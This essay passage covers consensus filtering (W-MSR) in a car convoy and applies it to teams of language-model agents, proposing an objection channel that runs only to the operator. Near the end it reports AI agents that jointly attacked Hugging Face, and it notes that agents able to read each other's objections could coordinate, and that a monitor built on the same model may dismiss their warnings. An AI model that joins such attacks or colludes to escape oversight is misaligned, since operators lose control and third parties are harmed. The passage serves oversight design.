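Suppose the car that reported 100 metres isn't faulty. It is at the front of the convoy and has just detected ice, so it proposes a much larger gap. The other four cars haven't reached the ice and propose 9, 10, 11 and 12 metres. All five can communicate and use W-MSR with F = 1.

The other cars discard the 100. The front car also follows the procedure. It discards the 9 and averages the rest with its own 100, which reduces its gap from 100 metres to about 33. After two more steps the gap is 12 metres, and the whole convoy settles at about 11. W-MSR has worked as designed, but the only car with information about the ice no longer keeps a longer gap because of it.

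Plain averaging wouldn't solve this, since 28.4 metres may also be too close on ice. W-MSR suits questions where every reliable agent has a comparable estimate, such as the air temperature. It works poorly when one agent knows something the others don't, because it filters values only by how far they are from the rest. The method in *Competition-Based Resilience* would at least leave the front car closer to 100, because each agent keeps giving some weight to its starting value, but it wouldn't make the other cars take the front car's value into account.

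Teams of language models face the same conflict. An inspector may "correct" the one agent that is right. Resetting the conversation can be worse, because an agent may become uncertain when it notices that something doesn't fit, and the reset deletes its doubts. In the fishing simulation, the agents began their new discussion without knowing there had been an earlier one.

In the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A rule that treated any agent as faulty for acting differently from the majority would have flagged that agent.

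### A separate channel for objections

One solution is to keep objections separate from the values that agents average. The front car would still help agree on the gap, but it could also send a message reporting ice at kilometre 30, with its sensor reading and the time. The other cars would check this report against their own sensors or ask the road authority, instead of averaging it or counting votes on it. They would keep a larger gap until they had an answer.

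A faulty car could abuse this channel by reporting ice all day. The convoy could require F + 1 cars to make the same report, which guarantees that at least one of them is reliable if no more than F are faulty. But the convoy would then ignore a car that is the only one to see the ice, which is the case the channel is meant for. It seems better to let each car trigger one unconfirmed slowdown per hour and require evidence for any more. Two faulty cars in a convoy of 20 could then cause at most two slowdowns an hour with false reports. The convoy could also tighten the limit for cars whose reports keep failing the check, using the reputation for accurate reporting that Ye and Steinhardt describe.

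The convoy should also restrict what an unconfirmed objection can do. If an objection can only increase the gap between cars, a false one usually delays the convoy by a few minutes. If it could also make the convoy speed up or change route, a saboteur could do more harm with it than by manipulating the average. Increasing the gap can also be dangerous, because sudden braking in heavy traffic can cause a collision. The cars should therefore slow down gradually unless their own sensors confirm the danger.

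Objections also need to reach somebody outside the group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had conventions for objecting to one another, including messages marked VETO and STOP, but used these to manage shared resources and avoid interfering with each other. An objection to the attack itself would have gone to other agents, most of which were taking part in it.

If agents are supposed to work separately, the channel should run only from each agent to the operator, because agents that could read one another's objections could use the channel to coordinate. The operator may then struggle to keep up with the messages. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident would have taken one person almost 1,200 hours to read. The operator could have a program sort the objections first, but if that program runs on the same model as the agents, it may dismiss the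 same warnings the agents would.
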